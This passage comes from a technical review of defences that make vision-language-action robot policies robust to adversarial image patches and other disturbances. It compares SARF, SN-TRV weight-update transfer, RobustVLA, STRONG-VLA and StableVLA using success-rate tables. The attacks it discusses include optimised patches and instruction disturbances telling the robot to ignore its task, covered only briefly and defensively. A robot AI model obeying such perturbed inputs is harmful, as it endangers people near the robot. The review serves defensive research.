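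*VLAGuard* adds a fourth loss, which compares how the student's and teacher's attention changes from one camera image to the next. This is useful because a policy tends to stay fixed on the patch once the patch has captured its attention. In simulation, the average failure rate under the re-optimised attack was 25.9% with the new loss and 28.6% without it. On the robot, success under attack rose from 23.0% to 67.4% over five tasks. Here too, only the undefended policy was tested on clean inputs, and it succeeded in 71.6% of trials.

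### Where the clean cost comes from

Zhang and colleagues retrained the policy on the Spatial suite with parts of the loss removed, which provides the most useful evidence of how much the defence reduces performance on clean inputs.

| Losses used in training | Clean failure | Failure, random patch | Failure, AGSD | Clean cost | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 14.4 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 0.2 | 97% |
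| Without geometry | 14.0 | 21.5 | 35.8 | −0.2 | 75% |
| Without feature anchoring | 31.6 | 34.9 | 37.2 | 17.4 | 73% |
| Without attention distillation | 14.2 | 44.6 | 87.5 | 0.0 | 15% |
| Attention distillation only | 34.7 | 41.1 | 54.4 | 20.5 | 53% |
| Geometry only | 37.9 | 59.8 | 81.6 | 23.7 | 21% |

*OpenVLA on Spatial, from Zhang and colleagues. Failure rates are in percent. Clean cost, in points, and recovered share follow from them and the undefended policy's rates of 14.2% clean and 100% under AGSD.*

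Every version with feature anchoring loses almost no performance on clean inputs, while every version without it loses at least 17 points. Protection against AGSD depends mainly on attention distillation. Without it, the failure rate under attack is 87.5%, close to the 90.2% for encoder fine-tuning on the same suite. If all the versions were trained on the same patches, familiarity with the attack cannot explain much of SARF's success.

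The versions without geometry and without feature anchoring recover nearly the same share of the lost success, 75% and 73%. One of them loses nothing on clean inputs and the other loses 17.4 points. Because the two are about equally robust, the 17.4-point drop must come from how the policy was trained, not from robustness itself.

The attention formula suggests how this can happen. Attention distillation controls the weights, which determine how much of each square's value the model uses, but it puts little restriction on the values themselves. An encoder can learn to direct attention to the gripper while changing the vectors that describe it, and the frozen language model has learned to work only with the old vectors. The policy then attends to the right place but misjudges what is there, with or without a patch. This would explain why, without feature anchoring, the clean failure rate is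 already 31.6% and AGSD adds only 5.6 points.

With feature anchoring and geometry but no attention distillation, the policy fails 44.6% of the time under a random patch, more than the undefended policy's 35.8%. This fits poorly with the result for encoder fine-tuning, which works in a similar way but lowered the failure rate to 19.4%. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The experiment shows that a better loss can remove a drop in clean performance caused by a poor one, but not that such a loss always exists. It covers only one model and one suite, Spatial, where OpenVLA coped best with the distortion that remained after encoder fine-tuning. The same group designed the attack and the defence. The group also seems to have removed each loss term without retuning the weights of the others, so the attention loss alone, with a lower weight, might have reduced clean performance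 by less than 17 points.

*VLAGuard* does not independently confirm these results. Its version of the experiment is described as covering all of LIBERO, but several entries are identical to the Spatial figures above, including the 31.6% and the 87.5%. Some of its encoder fine-tuning results are also listed next to the wrong attack.

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study by a different group, also supports this, though it tested no attacks. It recorded where people looked while they steered a robot, and trained pi-0.5 to attend to the same places. Over six tasks on a physical robot, the ordinary policy succeeded 59.5% of the time. With a weight of 0.001 on the attention loss, success rose to 73.5%, but it was 58.0% at a weight of 0.01 and 38.0% at 10. The choice of target also mattered, as training the policy to spread its attention evenly over the image reduced success to 49.5%.

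These weights are not comparable with SARF's, because the two losses have different targets. SARF steers the student towards the original policy's attention on clean images, which limits the harm but also passes on any flaws in that attention. Pani and colleagues used human gaze as the target and raised OpenVLA's average success on six robot tasks from 45.2% to 55.7%. An attention loss can thus improve performance on clean inputs, though they did not test whether the improved policy also resists patches.

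## Moving a learned defence to a new task

Developers must repeat the training for encoder fine-tuning or SARF for every policy. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT come as a separate model for each LIBERO suite, as Xu and colleagues note, so defending all four suites takes four rounds of training, each with its own attacked images. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (November 2026), Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid most of this work. They took the changes that fine-tuning had made to the encoder on two suites and added them to the encoders of policies trained for the other two.

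### Subtracting, averaging and rescaling

A network's weights are a long list of numbers, so one can subtract one copy of a network from another, weight by weight. If θ stands for the visual encoder's weights before the defence and θᴿ for the weights after it, the defence update from source task i is

Δᵢ = θᵢᴿ − θᵢ

Adding Δᵢ to the encoder of a policy for another task gives that policy a second-hand defence.

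Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the idea in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They added such differences to image and language models to improve them at new tasks, and subtracted them to remove unwanted behaviour. They found that the differences for separate tasks are usually close to perpendicular, and suspected that this is why several can be added to one model with little interference. The method requires models with identical architectures, and all of theirs started from the same pretrained weights.

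In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) show how much the starting point matters. They saved a language model at five stages of its pretraining, fine-tuned each version on mathematics, and added each update to the other versions. Without any update, the last version solved 65.5% of the problems in a school mathematics test. It solved 77.1% with the update from the version just before it, but only 19.6% with the update from the earliest version. The OpenVLA-OFT policies for different suites share a starting point, so they are good candidates for this kind of transfer. An OpenVLA-OFT update cannot be added to pi-0, because the two models' weights do not correspond.

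With M source tasks, Zhang and colleagues average the updates and then correct the length of the result:

mean update = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M

r = (‖Δ₁‖ + … + ‖Δ_M‖) ÷ M

transferred update = (r ÷ ‖mean update‖) × mean update

Here ‖…‖ is an update's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so r is the average length of the source updates. The correction is needed because averaging shortens updates that point in different directions. Suppose the encoder had only two weights and the source updates were (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular and both have length 1. Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), with a length of about 0.71, so the factor is 1 ÷ 0.71, or √2, and the transferred update is (0.71, 0.71). Two identical updates would need no correction. For any two updates of equal length, the factor is √(2 ÷ (1 + c)), where c is the cosine of the angle between them.

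Zhang and colleagues call the result a Source-Norm Transferable Robustness Vector (SN-TRV). Their main sources were the Spatial and Object suites, whose updates were almost perpendicular (cosine 0.094). The updates had an average length of 10.60, and their mean had a length of 7.84, which gives a factor of 1.352.

This factor depends only on the source updates, so the developer needs no attacked images from the new task. Ilharco and colleagues, by contrast, chose their scale on held-out data. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (Yadav, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) blends a robot policy's weights from before and after fine-tuning to help it cope with unfamiliar scenes, and also tunes the blend on one such scene. The drawback of skipping this tuning is that the sources' average length may not suit the new policy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge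 that their geometry does not guarantee the best robustness.

### Results on OpenVLA-OFT

Zhang and colleagues tested the transferred defences on Goal and Long, with the fixed two-camera EDPA patches they had used to test direct fine-tuning.

| Defence | Goal, clean | Goal, attacked | Long, clean | Long, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2 | 22.2 | 93.2 | 10.0 |
| Spatial update only | 93.0 | 87.2 (87%) | 90.2 | 68.6 (70%) |
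| Object update only | 92.8 | 80.0 (77%) | 92.6 | 60.6 (61%) |
| Plain mean of both | 94.6 | 76.6 (73%) | 90.4 | 62.0 (63%) |
| SN-TRV | 97.2 | 95.4 (98%) | 92.4 | 79.4 (83%) |
| Fine-tuning on the task itself | 96.4 | 96.2 (99%) | 92.6 | 85.2 (90%) |

*OpenVLA-OFT's success rates in percent over 500 runs each, from Zhang and colleagues, with the recovered share in brackets.*

A single update from another suite recovers most of the lost success. Much of what the encoder learns about patches is therefore not specific to the training task. This is plausible because EDPA attacks the encoder without regard to the action and every suite uses the same simulator. The shared simulator also makes these "new tasks" less new than a different robot in a different room would be.

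SN-TRV nearly matches fine-tuning on the task itself, but it takes little compute only if the defended source policies already exist. On clean inputs, it loses nothing on Goal and four runs out of 500 on Long, which could be chance. When the attacker re-optimised the patches against the defended policies, their success rate under attack fell to 81.2% on Goal and 46.6% on Long.

Combining the sources also seems to reduce the loss of clean success. The reported lengths and cosine imply that the two source updates are almost equally long, so SN-TRV changes the encoder by about as much as either of them. Yet on Goal, each single update lowers clean success by more than four points, while SN-TRV doesn't lower it at all. Averaging and rescaling may explain this, because they make anything the two updates share 1.35 times as strong as in the sources and anything found in only one of them 0.68 times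 as strong. If the shared part counters the patch and the rest reflects the images of one suite, the combined update will do better than either source both under attack and on clean inputs. The pattern is weaker on Long because the Object update alone lowers clean success by only 0.6 points.

### The clean cost on other policies

The small losses on OpenVLA-OFT do not carry over to the other two models.

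| Policy and suite | Clean success | Success under EDPA | Clean cost, SN-TRV | Clean cost, Spatial update only | Clean cost, direct fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Goal | 79.2 → 74.4 | 0.0 → 59.2 | 4.8 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| OpenVLA, Long | 53.8 → 52.2 | 0.0 → 27.4 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 97.2 → 97.2 | 22.2 → 95.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 93.2 → 92.4 | 10.0 → 79.4 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
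| pi-0, Goal | 93.8 → 92.8 | 49.6 → 89.8 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| pi-0, Long | 81.0 → 75.8 | 32.8 → 71.4 | 5.2 | 10.0 | 2.4 |

*Success rates in percent before and after adding SN-TRV, from Zhang and colleagues. The clean costs, in points, follow from their success rates.*

Each figure comes from 500 runs, so even SN-TRV's two largest losses on clean inputs, 5.2 and 4.8 points, are only about twice what chance would typically produce. Its average loss over all six rows is more reliable, at 2.2 points with a standard error of about 0.9. Direct fine-tuning loses 1.7 points on average, and the Spatial update alone loses 6.6. Compared with the Spatial update, SN-TRV loses less on clean inputs on average and performs better under attack in every row.

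The performance loss depends on the combination of model and task suite. For OpenVLA, it is large on Goal and small on Long, while for pi-0 it is the reverse.

The pi-0 rows test something slightly different from the others. Zhang and colleagues made both pi-0 updates from one clean checkpoint, and pi-0 normally comes as a single model for all four suites. If they added the updates back to that same checkpoint, as seems likely, then "Spatial update only" is the model defended on Spatial, tested on other tasks. Its 10-point loss on Long would then be an ordinary failure to generalise, because the anchoring term kept the encoder's output steady only on clean Spatial images. The directly fine-tuned pi-0, which had trained on all four suites, lost only 2.4 points on Long.

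### What the scaling test says about the trade-off

Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the mean update by several factors and ran OpenVLA-OFT with each. If greater robustness always reduced clean performance, a larger factor should raise success under attack and lower it on clean inputs.

| Factor | Goal, clean | Goal, attacked | Long, clean | Long, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undefended) | 97.2 | 22.2 | 93.2 | 10.0 |
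| 1 (plain mean) | 94.6 | 76.6 | 90.4 | 62.0 |
| 1.352 (SN-TRV) | 97.2 | 95.4 | 92.4 | 79.4 |
| 2 (sum of both updates) | 86.4 | 74.2 | 76.8 | 54.4 |

*Success rates in percent, from Zhang and colleagues.*

From 1 to 1.352, both kinds of success rise. From there to 2, both fall.

The exact factor matters little. Success under attack was 91.8% on Goal and 74.6% on Long with a factor of 1.25, and 93.6% and 76.2% with √2. The differences between SN-TRV and √2 could be due to chance, but the gain of 17 to 19 points over the plain mean is far too large for chance to explain.

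The rise in clean success is much less certain, because it amounts to only 13 runs out of 500 on Goal and 10 on Long. Zhang and colleagues made the same comparison on the original OpenVLA with two kinds of source defence, which gives six comparisons in all. Rescaling the mean raised clean success in five and lowered it by 1.4 points in the sixth. On average, clean success rose by 1.3 points and success under EDPA rose by 16 points.

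Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern with a different update. They kept only the half of the encoder's parameter groups on which the two sources agreed best, set the rest of the update to zero, and scaled up the remainder by a factor of 1.94, from a length of 5.48 to 10.60. Clean success rose by 1.6 points on Goal and 1.2 on Long, and success under attack rose by 8.6 and 12.4. Scaling the full mean by nearly the same factor, 2, did a lot of damage, so the damage probably depends on the final length of the update, which was 10.60 here and 15.68 for the full mean.

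These results do not fit well with a fixed trade-off in which every gain in robustness lowers clean success. Weakening this defence from 1.352 to 1 would lower success under attack by 17 to 19 points without improving clean success.

These results do not rule out a trade-off among the best achievable policies. The plain mean is a mediocre defence on both scores, so a policy can beat it on both even if the best policies must give up some of one score to gain on the other. No defended version did better on clean inputs than the undefended policy. Zhang and colleagues did not test factors between 0 and 1, where a mild defence might have shown a gradual trade-off. They ran the full set of factors only with fixed patches.

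The fall at factor 2 is also poor evidence for a trade-off, because the policy lost clean success without becoming more robust. *MAGIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which studies combining image and language models, offers a possible reason. Some layers work badly if their updates are enlarged even slightly, so using one factor for the whole network can do serious harm. *MAGIC* instead calculates a factor for each layer and avoids enlarging the updates of sensitive layers. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this method, which reached 84.2% under attack on Goal and 68.8% on Long. These results are better than the plain mean's but well below those of SN-TRV's single factor, so sensitive layers may not be the main problem at a factor of 1.352, even if they are at 2.

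Image classifiers can show the gradual trade-off missing from the robot test. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) started from a classifier trained to resist pixel perturbations and fine-tuned a copy for ordinary accuracy. Blending the two sets of weights in different proportions let them trade clean accuracy smoothly for accuracy under attack. Their blends lay between a model that was good on clean images and one that was good under attack, whereas the robot test starts at an average of two defences and moves outwards, so both results can be right.

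### The attacks a transferred defence resists

A transferred update protects against the attacks that its source defence resisted. Zhang and colleagues showed this on OpenVLA by transferring updates from encoder fine-tuning and from SARF, then testing each against EDPA and AGSD patches.

| Defence | Goal: clean | Goal: EDPA | Goal: AGSD | Long: clean | Long: EDPA | Long: AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
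| None | 79.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Encoder fine-tuning, direct | 77.2 | 60.4 | 2.8 | 51.0 | 27.6 | 1.0 |
| Encoder fine-tuning, transferred | 74.4 | 59.2 | 2.0 | 52.2 | 27.4 | 0.8 |
| SARF, direct | 79.0 | 74.6 | 73.0 | 53.4 | 46.0 | 43.2 |
| SARF, transferred | 76.2 | 72.4 | 71.8 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 43.2 |

*OpenVLA's success rates in percent, from Zhang and colleagues. "Transferred" means SN-TRV with updates from Spatial and Object.*

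Rescaling the update did not help encoder fine-tuning against AGSD, because a larger update in the same direction cannot add protection that the sources lacked. Developers therefore need to choose a source defence that works against the attacks they expect.

The near-ties between direct and transferred SARF under AGSD may make transfer look better than it is. The direct figure for Long is identical to the one Zhang and colleagues reported in the SARF paper, where the attacker had re-optimised the patch against the defended policy. In the transfer experiments, patches are normally optimised against the undefended policy, which is an easier test for the defence.

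On clean inputs, direct SARF loses 0.2 points on Goal and 0.4 on Long, while the transferred version loses 3.0 and 1.8 and is no more robust. Any extra loss must therefore come from transferring the defence, not from added robustness. These differences are again close to the noise, though the transferred version loses more on both suites.

### Robot trials

Zhang and colleagues tested SN-TRV on the PiPER arm with two-camera pi-0 policies and printed EDPA patches. For each task, they used updates from two of the other tasks, and each result comes from 100 trials.

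| Task | Clean, undefended | Patch, undefended | Patch, one source | Patch, SN-TRV | Patch, direct fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 82 | 29 | 35 | 55 | 59 |
| Open drawer | 70 | 22 | 28 | 47 | 50 |
| Stack cube | 64 | 18 | 25 | 41 | 43 |
| Long task | 56 | 12 | 22 | 40 | 42 |
| Average | 68.0 | 20.3 | 27.5 | 45.8 | 48.5 |

*Success rates in percent on the physical robot, from Zhang and colleagues. "One source" is the average result of two separate single-source transfers.*

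SN-TRV recovered 53% of the lost success, and direct fine-tuning recovered 59%. Most of the shortfall was therefore already present in the source defence, and the transfer added little to it.

Single updates recovered only 15% of the lost success on the robot, much less than in simulation, where the Spatial update recovered 81% for pi-0 on Goal and 64% on Long. Real tasks may have less in common than LIBERO suites do, which would make an update from one task less effective on another. Zhang and colleagues did not test the plain mean on the robot, so their trials do not show how much of the benefit came from a second source and how much from rescaling.

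As in the SARF trials, Zhang and colleagues report clean success on the robot only for the undefended policies. By the same reasoning, the defence could have lowered clean success on the robot by up to about 22 points. In simulation, pi-0 lost between 1 and 5 points, but the weak single-source results are a reason not to assume that the robot would lose as little.

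## Training against many kinds of disturbance

Besides adversarial patches, a robot may have to cope with a bumped camera, an instruction garbled by a speech recogniser, or a worn motor that does not carry out the chosen action exactly. Several groups have therefore trained whole policies, or a new part added to them, to handle many disturbances at once. Most of the disturbances they test are random or natural, so their experiments are better evidence of how the training affects performance on clean inputs than of how well it protects against an attacker.

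Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) present the broadest of these defences in *RobustVLA*. They tested pi-0 and OpenVLA on LIBERO under 17 disturbances. Five affect the robot's actions, six the images, three the instruction and three the surroundings (a push on the arm, stray objects and changing light). Errors in the actions did the most harm. Action noise of 2.5% of the permitted range lowered pi-0's success rate to 52.4%, and noise of 5% made it fail completely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also use the name RobustVLA, for a different method based on reinforcement learning.

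### Worst-case actions and consistent inputs

RobustVLA adds two terms to the policy's ordinary training loss. For pi-0, this is the flow-matching loss. Write a for the demonstrated action chunk, z for the random noise, t for the share of a in the blend, and f for the direction that the network predicts:

ordinary loss = ‖f(t·a + (1 − t)·z, o) − (a − z)‖²

Here o is the observation, which includes the instruction. The output term shifts the demonstrated action by a small error δ and looks for the error that makes the loss largest:

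output loss = max over δ of ‖f(t·(a + δ) + (1 − t)·z, o) − (a + δ − z)‖²

Each component of δ is at most 0.03, and the training approximates the worst δ in three gradient steps. For OpenVLA, which outputs bins, the shifted action must stay in the correct bin or one next to it.

The output term trains the policy to reproduce slightly wrong actions, because the target moves with the error. Guo and colleagues compare this to label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence by making the training answers less definite. The worst error also tends to point in directions where the policy already fits the demonstration badly, so those cases count for more. But the training data are still recorded demonstrations, which don't show where a wrong movement would have left the arm.

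The input term disturbs the observation and keeps the demonstrated action as the target:

input loss = ‖f(t·a + (1 − t)·z, d(o)) − (a − z)‖²

The disturbance d might rotate the image or reword the instruction, but it doesn't change the correct action. On top of d, the training adds a pixel perturbation of up to 8/255, also optimised in three steps. All three losses have equal weight. The ordinary loss serves the same purpose as the anchoring term in encoder fine-tuning, but it keeps the policy close to the demonstrations instead of the original model's outputs.

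### Choosing the most harmful disturbance

Each training step uses one type of input disturbance, and some are much easier to learn than others. Guo and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to balance playing the best machine so far against trying the others. The upper confidence bound rule picks the disturbance with the highest score:

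score = r + α × √(ln n ÷ N)

Here, n is the number of training steps so far, N is the number of times training has used this disturbance, and α, set to 1, controls how much the rule explores. The reward r is the loss with the disturbance minus the loss without it, rescaled by a running mean and standard deviation. A disturbance therefore scores highly if it currently raises the loss a lot or if training has rarely used it.

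Suppose there are only two disturbances, and after 100 steps the training has used image noise 90 times and rotation 10 times. Noise has a reward of 0.5 and rotation 0.2. The scores are

noise: 0.5 + √(4.61 ÷ 90) = 0.73

rotation: 0.2 + √(4.61 ÷ 10) = 0.88

The rule picks rotation, although noise does more harm. If the rewards stay the same, rotation's score falls below noise's after seven more steps, and the rule switches back to noise.

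### What RobustVLA gains and what it costs

| Kind of disturbance | pi-0 | Recovered share, pi-0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (5) | 44.5 → 53.3 | 17% | 17.7 → 25.4 |
| Images (6) | 62.6 → 90.0 | 82% | 29.7 → 53.8 |
| Surroundings (3) | 74.8 → 76.9 | 10% | 50.6 → 53.4 |
| Instructions (3) | 80.9 → 88.5 | 50% | 55.4 → 66.4 |
| All 17 | 62.6 → 76.6 | 42% | 34.4 → 47.6 |

*Success rates in percent before and after RobustVLA training. The group averages and recovered shares follow from the individual results of Guo and colleagues.*

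The average gain is 14.0 points on pi-0 and 13.2 on OpenVLA. The paper's headline figures of 12.6 and 10.4 points are smaller because they measure RobustVLA's gain over BYOVLA, a method that edits distracting regions out of the image while the robot runs. Most of the benefit is against image disturbances. Action errors remain a serious problem, as expected, because the training cannot expose the policy to their consequences.

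On clean inputs, pi-0's success fell from 96.0% to 95.5%. With the usual 500 runs per suite, the drop is ten runs out of 2,000, which could easily be chance. Guo and colleagues give no clean success rate for OpenVLA, whose success fell more than pi-0's in several of the earlier experiments.

They also trained versions of pi-0 with parts of the method missing.

| Training | Clean success | Average over 17 disturbances |
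|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 62.6 |
| Randomly chosen input disturbances | 94.8 | 61.8 |
| Output term only | 96.0 | 64.8 |
| Input term only | 94.9 | 71.7 |
| Both terms, without the bandit rule | 94.9 | 69.3 |
| Full RobustVLA | 95.5 | 76.6 |

*pi-0's success rates in percent, from Guo and colleagues.*

The most robust version does not have the lowest clean success. But the differences in clean success between versions are small, and the settings of the bandit rule affect clean success just as much. Exploring more (α = 1.5) lowered it to 93.8%, while counting the uses of each disturbance over a longer window of recent steps raised it to 96.2%. Robustness to image disturbances hardly changed in either case. A different choice of settings could therefore easily produce a change as large as the reported half-point drop in clean success.

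The size of the action error used in training has a clearer effect. As the limit on δ rose from 0 to 0.015, 0.03 and 0.06, clean success fell from 96.0% to 95.8%, 95.5% and 93.9%. Average success under the five action disturbances went from 44.5% to 51.8%, 53.3% and 53.2%. Most of the improvement came with the limit at 0.015, which lowered clean success by only 0.2 points. Raising the limit from 0.03 to 0.06 lowered clean success by 1.6 points without making the policy more robust.

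Guo and colleagues also tested RobustVLA on a physical FR5 arm, using four tasks with 25 demonstrations each. Every policy, defended or not, succeeded in all clean trials, so these trials could not detect a small loss from the defence. The robot trials of SARF and SN-TRV do not include the defended policy's clean success. Under disturbances, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than pi-0's. More data narrowed the gap. On one task, increasing the demonstrations from 25 to 100 raised pi-0's success under disturbances from 37.5% to 65.0%, and RobustVLA's from 92.5% to 95.0%.

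### Learning robustness first and the task again afterwards

Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRONG-VLA* that clean and disturbed inputs require conflicting behaviour, because a policy should use fine detail in a clean image but ignore it in a corrupted one. They therefore split the training into two stages with the same loss. The policy first trains for 50,000 steps on disturbances of growing severity, starting with the instructions and then moving to the images. It then trains for another 8,000 steps on clean data only, at a tenth of the learning rate.

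| Policy | Clean | 12 instruction disturbances | 16 image disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 70.25 → 69.25 | 46.4 → 63.0 | 52.4 → 55.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.50 → 95.75 | 54.1 → 86.4 | 93.5 → 95.0 |
| pi-0 | 89.75 → 92.50 | 53.5 → 77.5 | 86.4 → 91.3 |

*Success rates in percent before and after STRONG-VLA training. The averages follow from the individual results of Xie and colleagues.*

All the success rates are multiples of 0.25%, which suggests 400 runs per condition. With that many runs, chance could account for all three changes in clean success. The gains are mostly against disturbed instructions, some of which tell the robot to ignore its task. OpenVLA gained only about three points against image disturbances.

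Besides repairing clean performance, the clean stage improved success under image disturbances, even though its data contained no disturbances. After the first stage alone, OpenVLA succeeded in 45.0% of runs under the image disturbances it had trained on, slightly less than the original model's 47.0%. The clean second stage raised this to 51.3%. However, a single stage that mixed clean and disturbed data reached 51.1%, so separating the stages added almost nothing for images. Separation helped more with familiar instruction disturbances, where the two-stage version reached 68.1% and the mixed version 65.6%. Xie and colleagues also report lower clean success for the mixed version, but give no figure.

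Their measurements cast some doubt on the conflict. They computed the cosine between the gradients of the loss on clean and on disturbed inputs. If the cosine is negative, a small training step that helps with one kind of input harms the other. In the original OpenVLA, the cosine was 0.09 for disturbed instructions and 0.51 for disturbed images. The first value is low, which may slow learning, but both are positive, so a small enough step towards robustness would also have reduced the clean loss.

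STRONG-VLA cut OpenVLA's clean loss from 0.257 to 0.013, but the policy's clean success rate fell by a percentage point. A lower loss does not guarantee a higher success rate because the loss measures how well the policy reproduces demonstrated actions, and success also depends on what happens after the policy makes an error.

On a physical robot, STRONG-VLA raised OpenVLA-OFT's success under five disturbances from 31 to 66 out of 100 trials. Clean success stayed at ten out of ten on one task and fell from eight to six on the other. A drop of two trials is too small to establish a loss, but the true loss could also be large.

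### Robustness without disturbed training data

*StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gains robustness by changing the network, without training on any of the test corruptions. It modifies the projector between the visual encoder and the language model. An ordinary projector passes on noise along with useful detail. StableVLA adds a parallel path that filters the encoder's output by channel, where a channel is the numbers at one position in the vectors of all the image squares.

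The filter measures how strongly each pair of channels varies together across the image. It turns each result into a gate between 0 and 1, and uses the gates to decide how much of each channel to pass on:

output = ordinary projector's output + w × filtered output

Training also sets the weight w. An object tends to affect many channels in the same squares, while random noise affects each channel independently, so the gates should suppress the noise.

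The baseline is VLA-Adapter, a small policy with the same design except for the projector. Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, clean success was 96.2% with the ordinary projector and 96.7% with the new one. Under the most severe level of 18 or 19 corruptions, such as blur, snow and sensor noise, success was 40.3% with the ordinary projector and 67.4% with the new one. The new projector recovered 48% of the success lost to corruption without measurably reducing clean success. However, Fu and colleagues adjusted one training setting to the type of task, which may have helped a little.

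Removing the direct path and keeping only the filter barely changed clean success on LIBERO, from 96.6% to 96.3%. On CALVIN, a benchmark in which the robot attempts five subtasks in a row, the average number completed on clean inputs fell from 4.17 to 1.64, because the filter had removed detail that is needed on CALVIN but apparently not on LIBERO. A defence that doesn't reduce clean performance on LIBERO may therefore still reduce it considerably elsewhere. Restoring the direct path brought the detail back and also raised robustness, so the loss was avoidable in this case.

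On a physical two-armed robot, StableVLA matched VLA-Adapter's clean success on three tasks and exceeded it by one trial out of ten on the fourth. Disturbances lowered StableVLA's success by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 36 for VLA-Adapter and 34 for pi-0.5. But pi-0.5 still succeeded slightly more often than StableVLA under disturbances, at about 48% against 44%, because its clean success rate was much higher, at 82.5% against 60%.

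### Random disturbances and optimised attacks

These gains may not carry over to deliberate attacks. In a model whose output is a weighted sum of d pixel values, with weights all of size w, changing each pixel by ε in a random direction typically moves the output by ε × w × √d, because most of the changes cancel. An attacker who chooses each direction to match the sign of its weight moves the output by ε × w × d, which is √d times as far. OpenVLA's input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so the factor would be about 388. Real networks are not this simple, but robot policies are also more vulnerable to optimised changes than to random ones. Encoder fine-tuning made patches of random noise almost harmless to OpenVLA, but optimised patches of the same size still lowered its performance by 39 points.

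StableVLA's mechanism may be especially easy to bypass because it relies on noise affecting the channels independently, and an optimised pattern can affect many of them together. Xu and colleagues found patches that resemble a robot arm, and the filter would probably treat patches like these as an object.

A defence can work well against one kind of random disturbance and poorly against another. Xie and colleagues compared STRONG-VLA and RobustVLA on OpenVLA under the conditions that Guo and colleagues had used. Under strong image noise, the policy succeeded in 0.8% of runs without a defence, 1.0% with STRONG-VLA and 60.9% with RobustVLA. Under colour changes, it succeeded in 31.0% of runs without a defence, 69.3% with STRONG-VLA and 38.1% with RobustVLA. Xie and colleagues attribute STRONG-VLA's failure under noise to its being trained on milder noise than RobustVLA was.

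Of the two, RobustVLA is more likely to resist an attacker, because its training includes an optimised pixel perturbation. But none of its 17 tests includes an optimised image attack, and even its "adversarial prompts" are ordinary instructions with typing errors and irrelevant remarks added.

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *RoVLA*, also optimise disturbances during training, but inside the network. Their policy uses flow matching, in which the true direction from the noise to the action is the same at every stage of the blend. One loss therefore penalises differences between the directions that the policy predicts at two stages. The training then shifts the image vectors v, and likewise the readings of the robot's state, in whichever direction most increases this loss:

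shifted v = v + η × gradient ÷ ‖gradient‖

The step size η has an upper limit. A further loss trains the policy to predict the same direction after the shift as before it. The method also trains on paraphrased instructions. Changing the vectors takes less computation than searching for a harmful image, but the shifted vectors may not correspond to any real image, and a patch may produce vectors that the training did not cover. Luo and colleagues report that the method outperforms strong baselines on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered viewpoints, lighting, backgrounds and instructions. These are again natural changes, so the results do not establish resistance to patches.

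Training against an optimised attack can have a side effect that ordinary clean tests may miss. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) optimised coloured or otherwise targeted illumination to disrupt a policy, and found that robustness to it can leave VLAs "blind to color". A plausible explanation is that a policy trained to take the same action under every kind of light can learn to ignore colour. It would then have trouble with an instruction to pick up the red cup instead of the blue one. RobustVLA's input term assumes that a disturbance leaves the meaning of the scene unchanged, which is false if the disturbance hides something the task depends on.

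Policies with several cameras could learn another such shortcut by neglecting a camera that is often disturbed in training. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) found that five of the six policies it tested depended more on the wrist camera than on the outside one. Pi-0 succeeded in 92.5% of runs without a disturbance, but in only 48.8% or 7.6% with one camera available, depending on which one remained. A policy trained to manage with one view would presumably do better, but it would still lack information that the other camera provides. Measuring success with each camera removed in turn, before and after applying a defence, would show whether the policy had come to neglect one of them.

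### Whether the training also acts as data augmentation

Developers often train image models on rotated, recoloured or cropped copies of their data, a practice called data augmentation, because the variety helps the models on ordinary images too. Training against disturbances also adds variety, so it could raise a policy's success rate on clean inputs and hide a loss caused by making the policy robust.

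The best candidate for a real gain on clean inputs is pi-0's rise of 2.75 points with STRONG-VLA. That rise is within the range of chance, and extra training might also explain it. The defended policy received thousands more training steps than the original model it was compared with, including 8,000 on clean data. An undefended policy with the same extra clean training might have improved as much. StableVLA's clean success also rose, by half a point, and it used the same data as its baseline.

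Guo and colleagues provide evidence against a general benefit from training on varied disturbances. Their version with randomly chosen input disturbances, the closest to plain augmentation, lowered pi-0's clean success by 1.2 points. It also slightly lowered average success under disturbances, although success rose under some kinds of image noise. The full method used similar disturbances and did better on both clean and disturbed inputs, so variety alone cannot explain its results.

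*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) separates the two effects more directly. It trains flow-matching policies to predict the same direction from different camera positions, and compares them with policies that saw the same images without this requirement. The requirement improved success from new camera positions, so the benefit did not come from the extra images alone. This comparison concerns robustness, and the requirement could affect clean success differently.

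If augmentation raises clean success, the effect should be largest where data are scarce and the undefended policy often fails. The LIBERO experiments with pi-0 leave little room for improvement because clean success rates are already 90% to 96%. The robot tasks of Guo and colleagues had only 25 demonstrations each, but the undefended policy already completed every clean trial.

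## Filtering images and detecting attacks while the robot runs

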